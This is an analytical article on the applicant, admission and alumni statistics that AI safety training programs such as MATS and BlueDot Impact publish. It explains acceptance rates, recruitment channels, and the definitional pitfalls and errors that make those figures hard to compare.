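# Applicant, cohort and alumni statistics published by AI safety training programs

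## The programs and what their figures count

AI safety training programs prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, mostly in technical research and policy. Some are free online courses that take a few dozen hours, and others are paid research fellowships that last for months. Many publish figures on who applies, who gets in and where former members work. These figures have some importance because the field is small. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 fellowship, MATS put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500 and the size of its own program at about 60.

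### MATS and its numbered cohorts

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a nonprofit that runs a research fellowship. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows in Berkeley or London commit 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks to a research project under one or more mentors, and meet with them for at least an hour a week. The mentors are working researchers, many at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For summer 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, housing, meals and a computing budget.

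Applicants to MATS choose a broad track, such as theory or policy, and then one or more streams within it. A stream is the part of the program led by one mentor or group of mentors, who choose their own fellows. The overall MATS acceptance rate is therefore an average across mentors who select separately. In Summer 2023, individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%. MATS used to call its fellows "scholars", and its older documents still use that word.

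Each round has a number, and much of the published data uses the number alone.

| Cohort | MATS's name for it | Main research phase |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | July to September 2023 |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | January to March 2024 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | June to August 2024 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | January to March 2025 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | June to August 2025 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | January to March 2026 |
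| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | June to August 2026 |
| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 | September to December 2026 |

According to MATS, its first four programs ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS's alumnus profile *Guang-Yuan Hao* places MATS 6.0 in summer 2024. The calls for applications to MATS 7.0 and 8.0 give the dates of those rounds, and MATS held its 9.0 symposium on 28 March 2026. MATS moved from two rounds a year to three with 11.0.

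A cohort number ending in .1 marks an extension, in which some fellows continue their research after the main program. MATS reported that the main 5.0 cohort had 63 people and that cohort 5.1, which ran from April to July 2024, had 36.

### BlueDot Impact and the other programs

BlueDot Impact, which began in Cambridge, England, in 2022 and now works from London, runs short courses. A typical one, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours, spread over either six days or six weeks. For each session, a participant does two to three hours of reading and writing, then joins about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. "Participant" here means anyone admitted to the course, whether or not they finished.

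Several smaller programs also publish figures. ARENA is a technical boot camp. SPAR is a research program that MATS recommends to people who want to strengthen a later MATS application. AI Safety Camp organises online teams around research projects. Pivotal runs a research fellowship in London, and ERA runs one in Cambridge that leans towards policy. A reader commenting in 2024 on MATS's winter retrospective said two-thirds of ERA's fellows that year worked on governance or technical governance. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers fellowships on policy questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports doctoral students, reported 240 applications and 14 fellows in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

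Some people attend more than one of these programs. BlueDot Impact reports that its alumni have gone on to MATS, ERA, Pivotal, ARENA and SPAR, and it includes MATS in its list of places where alumni work. Someone who takes a course, then a boot camp, then a fellowship, and then joins an AI company may be counted in the success figures of all three programs. Adding the programs' alumni totals would count that person three times.

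### Why a course and a fellowship do not compare

MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them. An online course can take most of the people who apply, since each extra group of eight needs little more than a facilitator and a time slot. Fellowships are harder to expand. In its Summer 2023 retrospective, MATS said that mentors' time was its main constraint and that it could not accept every good candidate. One mentor that summer took no one, having found no applicant who met the standard.

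A program's budget also affects its acceptance rate (people admitted divided by people who applied). Before Winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and staff estimated that the saving made room for about 18 more scholars. The cohort had 63 scholars from 429 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 15%. By that estimate, keeping the old stipend would have meant a cohort of about 45 from the same applicants, and a rate of about 10%.

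The application process also affects the acceptance rate by influencing who applies. MATS now asks for two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test at the first stage, and applicants who reach the empirical work test take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Staff acknowledged in 2023 that a demanding process would put off some promising people. A program with a less demanding application will tend to draw more casual applicants, so it can report a lower acceptance rate without choosing more carefully.

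Alumni outcomes are even harder to compare. A MATS fellow has spent at least 400 hours in the program and a BlueDot participant about 30, and the fellow had to show research ability before starting. Some fellows would have found similar work anyway. MATS asks scholars what they would have done without the program (the counterfactual). Among the Winter 2023–24 scholars, 13% expected that without MATS they would have spent the winter on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with another mentor.

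### From application to employment

The number of people shrinks at each step from hearing of a program to applying, receiving an offer, attending, finishing and finding work. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of applicants, people offered a place, attendees or graduates.

Programs can ask applicants which channel they came through, such as a friend's referral or an advertisement. People who heard of the program but never applied do not fill in the form, so figures on channels usually start with the applicant pool, meaning everyone who completed an application for one round.

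The fullest counts are in the MATS selection analysis, a set of unsigned web reports from 2026 on MATS's application data. The table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* adds up to 7,022 completed applications for cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. The number of people is smaller because many apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied in an earlier round. A few people also appear twice within one round. Cohort 10.0 drew 2,210 completed applications, including seven duplicates, from 2,203 people.

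MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows those 2,203 applicants through selection. A first screen passed 1,991 of them, and 804 reached the stage at which streams review applications. The streams ranked 189, meaning that each was on at least one stream's list of acceptable candidates. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waitlist. The 126 offers were 5.7% of everyone who applied, 16% of those who reached stream review and 67% of those whom a stream ranked. A writer could call any of the three a success rate. The number of offers also exceeds the planned cohort, which MATS's *Summer 2026* gives as 120 fellows.

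A program that admits people in stages can have two admission totals. In Summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants into a remote training phase. Two mentors then made a further cut, and 60 people went on to the research phase. The acceptance rate is 15% counting everyone accepted into training and 13% counting only those who went on to research.

Attendance and completion figures depend on what a program records. About a quarter of the Summer 2023 scholars attended none of the training phase's discussion groups, often because their mentors had assigned them other reading, but they still count as participants. BlueDot Impact conceded in its report on 2023 that it had no attendance tracking at the start of that year. It relied on patchy self-reports until it built a video system that logged attendance later that year. Its counts of early graduates are presumably based on the self-reports.

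Missing answers further reduce the number of people counted. At the end of Winter 2023–24, mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 scholars and judged that 77% of those 56 could produce a first-author paper at a top conference. That is about 43 people, or 68% of the full cohort if none of the other seven could. Similarly, the gender table for 10.0 in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers only 1,373 of the 2,203 applicants.

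Placement figures, which describe what alumni do for work after the program, are usually percentages of those who answered a survey. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs answered its survey, a response rate of 46%.

### Who writes the documents

Most of the detailed counts come from retrospectives, which program staff write after a round and post on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, discussion sites widely read in the field. Staff have an interest in reporting good results. MATS, for example, depends on donations and asked for them in its call for applications to MATS 7.0. But the retrospectives also include much that is unflattering, and readers can challenge them in public. When MATS staff cited mentors' ratings to show that scholars cared about reducing AI risk, a reader objected that many of those mentors worked at the AI companies whose appeal to scholars was in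 question. Staff responded by publishing the ratings split by type of mentor.

Retrospectives also contain errors. The one for Winter 2023–24 gives the number of mentors as 20 at the start but later lists 23. The Effective Altruism Forum has added automatic summaries to some posts, and these are less reliable than the posts. The summary for Summer 2023 gives an average of 10 professional connections per scholar, but MATS reported 4.5 connections and, separately, 5 potential collaborators.

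Impact reports cover a longer period and are meant to show the value of an organization as a whole. BlueDot Impact's report on 2023 gives a count of over 2,000 graduates since 2022, along with testimonials that its staff selected. The testimonials show what satisfied participants got out of the course, but not how common satisfaction was.

Figures on recruitment pages tend to be round and favourable, and to omit the total they are based on. In its call for applications to MATS 10.0, MATS reported about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security, with no cut-off date. Its application page announcing the Summer 2027 round gives 75%, for alumni from before 2026. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of a course, and claims more than 10,000 alumni on the same page. Multiplying these two figures would not give a reliable count of people in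 such roles, because the page doesn't state how many graduates the 25% is based on or what makes a role impactful, and "alumni" may include people who never finished.

Former participants answer alumni surveys, but the program writes the questions, decides whom to include and publishes the results. Deciding whom to include can change small figures substantially. MATS first listed five alumni as working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), then corrected the figure to three because two had not completed the program before the survey's cut-off.

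### The MATS selection analysis

Internal analyses are written for different readers, such as the people who run admissions, who can use bad news. The MATS selection analysis describes itself as part of an effort to evaluate how the 10.0 round chose its fellows and to help design the next one. It recommends giving less weight to a coding test that predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

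The front page, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and covers 31 analyses of cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, based on anonymized internal data. It has no named author, though it is written in the first person singular, and it is on a separate website from MATS's own. One note on a data problem ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did at least part of the work. Cohort 10.0 opened in June, but the front page, dated May, describes it as having just started, and other pages describe it in the past tense. The analysis can therefore cover how MATS selected the 10.0 fellows, but not how they performed.

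MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a software fault, repaired before the analysis began, that would have emptied the column recording whom the streams ranked. It also warns against relying on results from a single cohort, and notes that it applies no overall correction for the number of comparisons it makes, so some of its findings may be due to chance.

More seriously, the written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables above them. On the applicant pool page, MATS writes that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree is growing, but in the table it falls from 44% in 6.0 to 35% in 10.0. On the 2025 alumni survey page, MATS concludes that alumni credited the program with connections and a stronger résumé more often than with skills, but the table shows 32 mentions for skills, 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections. Both mistakes reappear in MATS's overview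 page, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which has no table to check them against.

The page on selection stages has a similar slip. According to its closing remarks, streams ranked about 30% of the applicants who reached stream review, but the table shows 189 out of 804, or 24%. The higher figure may be based on the introduction's rough count of 600 people reaching that stage.

When a summary and a table disagree, the table takes precedence, partly because the counts are consistent with one another. The 126 offers and 63 waitlist places add up to the 189 people ranked, and the seven duplicates account for the difference between 2,210 and 2,203. The tables still need checking. In the education table, the shares for each cohort from 6.0 to 9.0 add up to about 100%, but those for 10.0 add up to only 75% because the table leaves out applicants with no recorded level. The apparent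 drop in the share of applicants with doctorates, from 28% in 9.0 to 8% in 10.0, may be largely due to this omission.

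## How applicants hear about the programs

BlueDot Impact has published the most detailed figures on how applicants hear about a program, for the AI Alignment course it started in March 2024. The application form asked where applicants had heard of the course, and staff sorted the written answers into rough categories. Jones (2024) reviewed these answers in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Jones worked on the course and was writing mainly to help colleagues attract and choose stronger participants.

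### BlueDot's March 2024 course

Recommendations accounted for about 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants, which implies that applicants who came through a recommendation were about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as other applicants.

Twenty percent of all accepted participants had heard of the course through the effective altruism community, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Another 20% came through generic referrals, and 15% came through the website or advisers of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism. The last 5% came from five sources combined: MATS, GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship (a program for high-school students) and two YouTube video makers, Rational Animations and Rob Miles. A "recommendation" could therefore be a friend's advice or a mention in a widely watched video.

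The next largest channel was organic (unpaid) search results. It supplied 8% of applications and 8% of accepted participants, so these applicants got in at about the average rate. Only 7% of participants who came through search dropped out, the lowest rate of any channel, compared with 17% across the course. BlueDot reworked its website in early 2024, and afterwards its pages appeared in Google results about 16 times as often and got nearly three times as many clicks. Jones was wary of crediting the new website, because BlueDot was also running more courses and public interest in AI safety was growing.

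Acceptance rates differed much more between individual channels. The table below shows these rates alongside course outcomes. The first column of figures is a share of applicants, and the others are shares of participants. "Highly engaged" participants missed at most one session. A "high-quality" project was one that staff judged clear, new, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. The course-wide figure for projects comes from Jones (2024), *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, which covers the March round.

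| Channel | Accepted | Dropped out | Highly engaged | High-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | not given | not given | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | not given | not given | 16% |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 9% | 45% | "some" |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole course | not given | 17% | 30% | 15% |

The LinkedIn row needs the most caution. Jones wrote that BlueDot "did not collect great data" on paid marketing and that the advertisements brought in too few people to analyse properly. Jones doesn't say how many, but a group in which a third dropped out and a third were highly engaged could be as small as three, six or nine people. If nine people each had the course's average 15% chance of producing a high-quality project, none of them would produce one about 23% of the time. The finding that no strong participant came from advertising is therefore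 weak evidence about what people recruited that way can do. The 14% acceptance rate is somewhat more reliable because it is a share of applicants, a larger group. Nine acceptances would mean about 64 applications.

### From an even pool to an uneven cohort

At its March 2024 acceptance rates, BlueDot would admit 63 of every 100 applicants from LessWrong and 14 of every 100 from LinkedIn advertisements. If equal numbers applied from each source, about 82% of the people admitted from the two would come from LessWrong. To admit equal numbers from each, BlueDot would have needed 450 applicants from LinkedIn advertisements for every 100 from LessWrong.

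BlueDot's staff based most decisions on three open questions and ignored how applicants had heard about the program unless they mentioned it in one of their main answers. This kind of rule can still unintentionally favour some channels, such as LessWrong, if people from different channels tend to write different answers. Jones thought this had happened because applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety work and to have already thought about how they might contribute. Jones also found that vague answers about how they might contribute had held back some applicants who later did well.

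How participants did on the course provides a rough check on this explanation. If staff had only been rewarding familiar language, participants from LessWrong should have done no better than the rest, but they produced high-quality projects at twice the average rate. Jones suggested that LessWrong users are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. Participants from 80,000 Hours, whom staff accepted almost as readily, produced high-quality projects at barely above the average rate. The projects are not an independent test, because staff also judged them on relevance to AI safety, which again favors people who share BlueDot's framing. BlueDot's ratings of applications hardly predicted who would produce a good project.

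Staff rejected 85% of the applicants who came from the video channel Rational Animations, but those who got in were more engaged than average and less likely to drop out. The channel's viewers may have had to meet a higher standard in practice because their answers sounded less familiar to reviewers. Or its large audience may contain a few very keen people and many casual ones, and the reviewers told them apart correctly. The published percentages fit both explanations.

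MATS has tested the part about shared framing on a much larger pool. It asked applicants to its 10.0 cohort, in summer 2026, to rank AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by that score. Streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest fifth and 15.1% of the highest. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in, the figure was only about 53%.

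Agreeing with MATS about which risks matter was associated with success, but having had many kinds of contact with the field was not. This supports half of Jones's explanation, but it doesn't show that the agreement came from reading LessWrong or from any other channel, because the comparison didn't include channels. MATS calls the ranking question a low-effort and effective screen. If reviewers were already using the score in 2026, that use would itself produce some of the association.

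Applicants with personal ties to AI safety organizations also succeeded more often. MATS asked applicants for up to two referees and classified the referees by employer. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of everyone else. The second group includes 412 people with no classified referee, many of whom had failed an earlier stage before naming one. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9%, still less than half the first. The gap may reflect relevant experience rather than favouritism, since applicants with a referee at a safety organization have often worked with that person.

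### What BlueDot changed in its advertising

For the next round of the course, in June 2024, BlueDot Impact replaced all its advertisements, stopped targeting university students and concentrated on working professionals with a background in software or machine learning. It described its typical participant as living in a developed English-speaking country, often the US or UK. On LinkedIn it defined six audiences, including machine learning academics, employees of specific AI organizations and people who had already engaged with BlueDot there. It also tried four other platforms, including two small ones, Blind (a forum for employees of technology companies) and DEV (a community for programmers).

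Jones published what each platform cost. The acceptance rate in the last column is the cost per application divided by the cost per accepted application.

| Platform | Cost per application | Cost per accepted application | Implied acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £75.83 | £227.59 | 33% |
| Twitter | £136.82 | £345.30 | 40% |
| Blind | £804.89 | none accepted | 0% |
| Reddit | £1,574.55 | none accepted | 0% |
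| DEV | no applications | none accepted | – |

BlueDot Impact reported that LinkedIn applicants had a higher acceptance rate than those from other sources. The costs suggest that Twitter's rate was even higher, although LinkedIn was the cheaper way to find applicants BlueDot wanted. LinkedIn's acceptance rate rose from 14% in March to 33% in June. Better targeting may explain much of the increase, but BlueDot had also rewritten its application form in the meantime, and the March figure came from a small group.

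In August 2024 BlueDot Impact advertised its AI Governance course for the first time, having relied until then on referrals and unpaid promotion. *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter & Politico (AI Governance)* reports more than 1,100 applications, with about 15% of accepted applicants coming from paid marketing. A LinkedIn advertisement promoting the course certificate attracted applicants more cheaply than any other advertisement but had one of the worst acceptance rates. An advertisement like that enlarges the applicant pool and lowers the program's overall acceptance rate, but may hardly change the cohort.

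By October 2024 BlueDot had rewritten its advertisements again to stress the benefits and credibility of the course, and had begun advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Jones had not yet analysed the results closely. BlueDot Impact says that in early 2023 it did no marketing and depended on word of mouth.

### Where MATS and ARENA advertise

According to *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023), MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack workspaces, on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals (BlueDot's AI safety courses), and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It chose these channels to attract people who already wanted to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, in effect selecting applicants before they applied. Kidd wrote the post in reply to critics who thought programs like MATS were expanding the field too quickly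 and might train people who went on to make AI more powerful.

MATS wrote that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, and as evidence it published a chart of 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" But the answers came from an interest form for the Summer 2023 program, and most people who express interest never become scholars. If MATS's mentors favoured applicants from these communities, as BlueDot's reviewers seem to have done, the chart would understate how many scholars came from them.

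MATS widened its advertising for the same round. It posted on Twitter, and Rob Miles mentioned the program on YouTube and TikTok. It also tried harder to reach AI safety student groups, which had been growing. MATS expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. When it described these changes, applications were still open and it had not yet seen a large influx from the new sources.

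Experienced researchers were harder to reach. About 10% of MATS scholars were postdocs in 2023, and MATS wanted more of them. Its strategy assumed that the wider AI safety community would reach senior people on its behalf, which MATS itself said "seems false". After the following winter's program, MATS was still promising more outreach to experienced researchers and engineers. In its call for the Autumn 2026 round, MATS described itself as looking for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, but readers would need figures by channel to tell whether such people now apply.

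ARENA advertised its September 2025 boot camp on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety Slack channels and through its own mailing list, deliberately choosing channels where most people would already know something about AI safety. It used the same channels for the January 2026 round and reported about 370 applications, up from about 280, perhaps because the community that reads those channels is growing. ARENA doesn't say how many applicants came from each channel.

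Programs also recruit from one another. BlueDot's March 2024 figures list MATS and GovAI among its sources of participants. Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* advertises an online session on what strong fellowship applicants look like, for people considering applying to Pivotal before its 3 May 2026 deadline. An attendee might truthfully tell Pivotal that they heard of the fellowship through BlueDot, even if they first found BlueDot through an advertisement.

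BlueDot, MATS, ARENA and SPAR appear not to have published a breakdown for 2025 or 2026 like BlueDot's from March 2024. MATS lists no finding about channels in the overview of its selection analysis. BlueDot evidently still collects the data, since the cookie notice on *AGI Strategy*, the page for its main introductory course, mentions measuring advertisements and linking visits to applications. BlueDot has also become more open about the course's framing. *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* says that the course is "not a corporate responsible AI course" and that BlueDot rejects more than half of applications. Some people whom BlueDot would have rejected in 2024 for having a different idea of AI safety may now decide not to apply, which would raise the acceptance rate for the channel through which they heard about the course.

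### The limits of "How did you hear about us?"

Asking applicants how they heard about a program invites one answer, but many come across it several times before they apply. One BlueDot participant told Jones that they read the curriculum and most of the website, then searched for BlueDot's name and found a favourable discussion on Reddit. That person could reasonably have answered "Google", "Reddit" or the name of whoever first mentioned the course. This may partly explain the low drop-out rate among people from organic search, if some of them had already heard of the course elsewhere and were researching it carefully.

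When applicants had heard of a course in more than one way, BlueDot Impact tried to split the credit between the sources. Its advertisements carried tagged links, so staff could compare the link an applicant had followed with what the applicant wrote. In BlueDot's example, someone arrives through a LinkedIn advertisement but first heard of the course from a friend, and staff would count that as 0.7 of an applicant for LinkedIn. The 0.7 is a judgement, and the June 2024 costs and acceptance rates all depend on similar judgements.

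Tagged links also miscount applicants. Someone who sees an advertisement and applies later by another route isn't counted towards it, and if someone copies the link and sends it to friends, their applications are wrongly credited to the advertisement. BlueDot found the platforms' own counts even less reliable. LinkedIn did not track applications from users in the European Economic Area, and Twitter's tracking didn't work at all.

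Free-text answers can also be too vague to sort. Many applicants wrote only "LinkedIn", which might mean a paid advertisement, a friend's post or a private message, and BlueDot's staff disagreed about how to count them. To settle this, they wrote to 125 people who had given that answer between mid-April and mid-July 2024, and 51 replied (Jones, 2024, *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*). Of those, 26 had seen a post by someone other than BlueDot, 15 had seen an advertisement, five had found the course in some other unpaid way, one had come through a job listing and four could not remember.

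Jones concluded that BlueDot could credit at least 32% of these applications (15 of the 47 people who remembered) to its paid advertising. That figure describes only people who replied, and the 74 who didn't might have been quite different. Depending on what those 74 and the four who had forgotten had seen, the true share among all 125 could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Jones published the review of the March course more than two weeks before this follow-up appeared, so staff couldn't use it as a guide when they sorted the March answers.

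Returning applicants also complicate the data on how people hear about MATS. About a quarter of MATS 10.0 applicants had applied before. MATS reports that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked applicants whose application history is known, or 46%. They first heard about MATS before an earlier round, so if they name that original channel again, a breakdown for 2026 will partly reflect outreach from previous years.

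The largest gap in this data is people who never applied. LinkedIn's prices in June 2024 imply that BlueDot paid to show its advertisements about 10,000 times for each application it received. BlueDot Impact's *3 lessons we learned from launching ads on DEV* estimates that, before trying DEV, BlueDot could have expected 100,000 views to lead to 200 clicks, eight visits to the application form and 1.2 applications. The form records nothing about people who scrolled past an advertisement or never saw one. MATS noticed a similar problem when it asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted, since anyone who had found the pay too low would not have been among them. MATS also could not learn from its application form how many senior researchers outside the AI safety community would have applied in 2023 if they had known about the program, and would have to ask people outside its applicant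 pool to find out.

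## How many people apply and how many are admitted

Application counts are available for seven consecutive MATS rounds. Taken at face value, they show that applications grew almost fivefold in three years while the number of places roughly doubled.

| Cohort | Applications | Admitted | Acceptance rate | What "admitted" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13% | scholars in the research phase |
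| 5.0, Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% | scholars in the research phase |
| 6.0, Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | about 8% | fellows supported |
| 7.0, Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 80 | about 9% | scholars MATS expected to accept |
| 8.0, Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% | fellows supported |
| 9.0, Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 87 | 6.7% | fellows supported |
| 10.0, Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 | 5.7% | offers |

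The first two rows come from MATS's retrospectives. From 6.0 onwards, the application counts come from MATS's selection analysis, but the admissions figures come from various other pages. MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, a profile of an alumnus, puts the 6.0 cohort at approximately 90. For 7.0, the table uses the 80 scholars that MATS said it expected to accept when it explained how it chooses mentors. Both numbers fit with DMANET's *[Opportunity] MATS Summer 2025 Applications Open* (2025), a MATS announcement on a mailing list, which gives about 80–90 scholars for the two rounds. MATS reported 98 fellows for 8.0 and 87 for 9.0. The 10.0 row uses offers because MATS's cohort figure of 120 dates from before the program ran.

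MATS accepted a higher share of applicants before this series began, taking 33% in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications. MATS's *Summer 2022* gives a cohort of 31, which would mean only about 94 people applied.

In this series, each summer round drew more applications than the winter round after it, perhaps because students are freer in summer. Comparing a round with the same season a year or two earlier is therefore fairer. Applications rose by 23% from 6.0 to 8.0, by 48% from 7.0 to 9.0 and by 52% from 8.0 to 10.0. MATS instead compares 10.0 with 7.0, the smallest round in its table, and describes the pool as about twice as large, although it was 2.5 times as large by MATS's own counts.

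### What counts as an application

The largest increase in the series, from 429 to 1,184, occurs where the source changes. The retrospectives count "applicants" without defining the word, while the selection analysis counts completed applications. Some of the increase is probably real, since MATS had 23 mentors in Winter 2023–24 and about 40 the following summer, including its first few in governance. But without a shared definition, it is safer to treat the table as two separate series.

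The later counts may also use different definitions. For Summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of applicants who submitted the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. With 98 fellows, the 4.3% rate implies about 2,280 first-stage applicants. The 7% rate fits the 1,454 in the selection analysis, which suggests that "completed" meant finishing every stage in that round.

The count for 10.0 starts earlier in the process, since the 2,203 people in MATS's table include 212 who failed the first screen. The matching figure for Summer 2025 would then be about 2,280 rather than 1,454, and the number of applicants would have stayed roughly level between the two summers instead of rising by half. This estimate comes from a rounded percentage, which MATS may have based on offers rather than fellows. Using offers would probably make the 2025 pool larger still. MATS's conclusion that its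 pool has grown substantially is therefore much less secure for the latest round than the table suggests.

The two Summer 2025 rates may also explain MATS's public figure of about 4–7%, because both ends of that range can come from a single cohort rather than from variation between rounds. By the broader count of applicants, MATS became slightly easier to get into, with the admission rate rising from 4.3% in Summer 2025 to 5.7% for 10.0 a year later.

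Duplicate applications matter much less. MATS found between 3 and 24 in each round. Even in MATS 8.0, which had the most, removing them would lower the count by less than 2%.

### Who counts as admitted

MATS reported a 15% acceptance rate for both Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24, but it counted people at different stages. For summer it counted the 69 people accepted into the training phase, and for winter the 63 who reached the research phase.

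That winter, only Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind studying the inner workings of AI models, still used a training phase to decide who stayed. MATS reported that he accepted 30 people into it and that 10 went on to the research phase. Including the other 20 brings the number admitted to 83, or 19% of applicants. The acceptance rate rose between the two rounds from 15% to 19% if everyone admitted to training is counted, or from 13% to 15% if only the research phase is counted. The stipend cut that winter probably explains much of the rise.

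Nanda's stream still selects people this way. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online phase for about 32 people, some of whom would continue into the main program. MATS includes Nanda's applicants in its overall figures for 10.0, but it is unclear whether the 126 offers cover everyone in the online phase. If they cover only those who continued, and a third continued as in 2023–24, MATS admitted about 21 more people to at least the first part of a program, which would raise the acceptance rate from 5.7% to 6.7%. Some of the people Nanda turned down may also have joined another stream, since MATS says that Arthur Conmy, another mentor that summer, planned to interview them.

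The figure rises to 8.6% when everyone whom a stream ranked in 10.0 is counted, including the waitlist. If people on the waitlist later took places that others had declined, the final number of offers would be higher than 126.

Mentors ask for many more scholars than MATS can support. For Winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars. If MATS had granted every request, it would have accepted about 25% of its 878 applicants instead of 9%. MATS would not have wanted to support all of those mentors, so 25% is an upper limit. Still, the unmet demand shows that a rejection does not necessarily mean an applicant was too weak to be useful to a mentor.

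### BlueDot's courses and other programs

Online courses can admit a much larger share of applicants. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 AI alignment course and made 342 offers, an acceptance rate of 76%. The course cost about £440 per student. BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators that year and sent last-minute messages to its contacts. It has since hired facilitators who each lead five to ten courses, and it has automated much of the administration.

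BlueDot's courses have nevertheless become harder to get into. BlueDot now rejects more than half of applications to AGI Strategy. It may have raised its standards, or more people who don't fit the course may be applying. The 2022 course had different content and a different applicant pool, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

BlueDot also used the 342 offers as its number of participants when it later calculated what share of them had gone into AI safety, even though it had not reliably recorded attendance. That total therefore includes anyone who accepted a place but never attended.

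BlueDot Impact's totals for all its courses are harder to interpret. Its report on 2023 counted over 2,000 graduates since 2022. BlueDot says in a general description of its work that it has trained over 5,000 professionals since 2022, and on its Technical AI Safety course page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. The last two totals probably differ mostly because the pages were written at different times, as BlueDot reports having raised $35 million in the general description and $71 million on the course page.

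The wording also differs. "Graduates" suggests people who finished, "professionals" may leave out students, and "people trained" could mean everyone admitted. In BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, 17% of participants dropped out. If the 10,000 figure includes everyone admitted and every course had the same dropout rate, about 8,300 people would have finished.

One person may also count more than once. BlueDot recommends taking AGI Strategy before its governance and technical courses, and the technical course before its project course, so someone who followed that advice could enrol three times. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so a total for all its courses includes people who came to learn about pandemics. It lists a two-hour self-paced course too, and does not say whether people who take it count as trained. Without knowing how BlueDot handles these cases, readers can use the 10,000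 figure to gauge the scale of its teaching, but not to tell how many people it has trained in AI safety.

Other selective programs are smaller. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepted 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applications, a rate of 5.8%, which is almost the same as for MATS 10.0. The rates are weak evidence of which program is harder to get into, because the foundation's fellowship is for doctoral students and MATS is open to any adult. ARENA received roughly 370 applications for its January 2026 boot camp, about a third more than for the previous one.

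### Why the totals cannot be added

Applicants to MATS 10.0 could choose several tracks, and MATS counted each person under every track they chose. Adding up the track counts can therefore overstate the number of applicants, even within this one round.

| Track selected | Applicants | Offers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
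| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Sum of the tracks | 3,465 | 186 | – |
| Actual number of people | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Adding up the tracks would overstate the number of applicants by 57% and the number of offers by 48%, because people who chose more than one track are counted in each. Someone who chose both Theory and Empirical and then joined an empirical stream counts as a success in both, so the 5.2% rate for Theory is not the chance of getting a place to do theory. In its commentary on the table, MATS wrongly states that the Theory and Compute Infrastructure tracks had higher pass rates than Empirical at most stages. Compute Infrastructure had a lower rate at every stage, and Theory had a higher one only when streams ranked applicants.

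Totals across rounds count repeat applicants more than once. By MATS's count, 26% of applicants to 10.0 had applied before. If the same share applied to each round from 7.0 to 10.0, the 7,022 completed applications since 6.0 would have come from about 5,500 people. The true number is probably higher, because fewer applicants to the earlier rounds had applied before. MATS could probably replace this estimate with an exact count, since its data include an identifier for each applicant that is meant to link the same person's records.

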